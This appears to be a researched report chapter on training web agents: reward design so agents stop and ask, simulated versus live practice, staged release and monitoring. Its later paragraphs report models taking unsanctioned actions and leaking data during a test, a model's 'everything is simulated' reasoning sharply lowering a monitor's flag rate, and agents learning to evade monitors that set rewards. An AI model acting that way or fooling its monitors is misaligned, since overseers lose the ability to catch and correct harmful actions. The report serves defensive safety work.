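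Builders can only vary what they think of, so they need some way to estimate how the agent will handle what they missed. They can keep a few kinds of fault out of training and use them only for testing. If an agent trained on timeouts and pop-ups also handles an unexpected logout, it has probably learned something general about checking its work. If it doesn't, adding more pop-ups to the training is unlikely to help.

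Teaching an agent to stop requires a change to the reward. Suppose it isn't sure whether it may take an action. With probability *p* the action is permitted and completes the task, which earns 1. Otherwise the action does damage and earns −*k*. Stopping to ask earns *s*. On average, acting earns more than asking if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k* > *s*, or equivalently *p* > (*s* + *k*) ÷ (1 + *k*)

A simple grader gives 1 point for success and 0 for either damage or stopping, so the agent scores best by acting whenever there is any chance of success. If damage scores −4 instead, acting is better than stopping only when the agent is more than 80% sure of success. If asking also scores half a point, acting is the best choice only when the agent is more than 90% sure.

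These numbers have to reflect the stakes of each action. If every mistake carried the same penalty, an agent might annoy users by asking permission before changing a search filter. The builder could set *k* near zero for actions the agent can undo, such as saving a favourite, and high for a non-refundable payment. The environment would also need simulated users who sometimes refuse, because an agent that always gets permission in training has no chance to learn how to respond to a refusal.

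The wording of instructions can help too. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its models to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, the agent has to guess whether the boundary still applies. Likewise, a user should tell a booking agent "Do not pay more than €300" rather than "The card has a limit of €300".

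### Practice on the live web

The main argument for training agents on real websites is that they encounter conditions there that developers would find hard to anticipate. *Fara-1.5* used live sites for most of its training examples and simulations for actions such as sending email. This division makes sense because searching and reading rarely change anything on a real site. But it means that agents practise consequential actions, where a gap in training does the most harm, only in simulation unless the developer gets the site owner's consent and uses test accounts.

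The agent should have extensive simulated practice first, because even Anthropic's finished models took unintended actions on real websites.

Live practice is also a poor way to learn from rare events. If a real site times out during one of eight attempts, that attempt will probably fail, and training will discourage whatever the agent did in it. Recording the fault and rebuilding it on the simulated site, where it can occur in all eight attempts, is more useful. The comparison between WebHarbor's simulated training and training on 704 live sites gives no sign that live practice produces a better agent on average. The value of live practice is in revealing what the simulation lacks, and a small, closely watched amount may be enough.

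### Releasing in stages

Users will eventually encounter conditions that the builder and the live practice both missed. A developer can limit the damage by releasing an agent to a small group first, watching what it does and widening access gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for this approach. It notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network were hard to test in 24 hours.

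The first stage has to be large enough to reveal rare problems. A condition that affects one session in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in 500 sessions. Even in 3,000 sessions, a monitor that detects half of the cases has a 78% chance of catching at least one. Monitoring is also less useful for irreversible harm, since even the first detected case may be unacceptable. When a payment can't be reversed, asking the user to confirm it first offers better protection than a larger trial.

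An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was given the model's reasoning that everything was simulated, and about 50% without that reasoning. A separate filter from Anthropic's coding product, which checks each action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's but only 7% of the internal model's. A monitor for a booking agent should check payments and changed records before it reads the agent's explanation.

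The timing of the alarm matters as much as its accuracy. In the UK test, unsanctioned actions occurred between 25 and 28 July before a general security alert about data leaving the network revealed them. UK AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since added monitoring during the tests, tightened limits on internet access, and resumed most of its evaluations.

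Developers can turn what monitors find into new tasks in the training environments, but using the monitor itself as a grader is risky. If every flag lowers the reward, the agent may learn to avoid flags instead of the behaviour that triggers them. Anthropic ran into this problem when it extended its real-time classifier from evaluations to reinforcement learning, and modified the training version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection.
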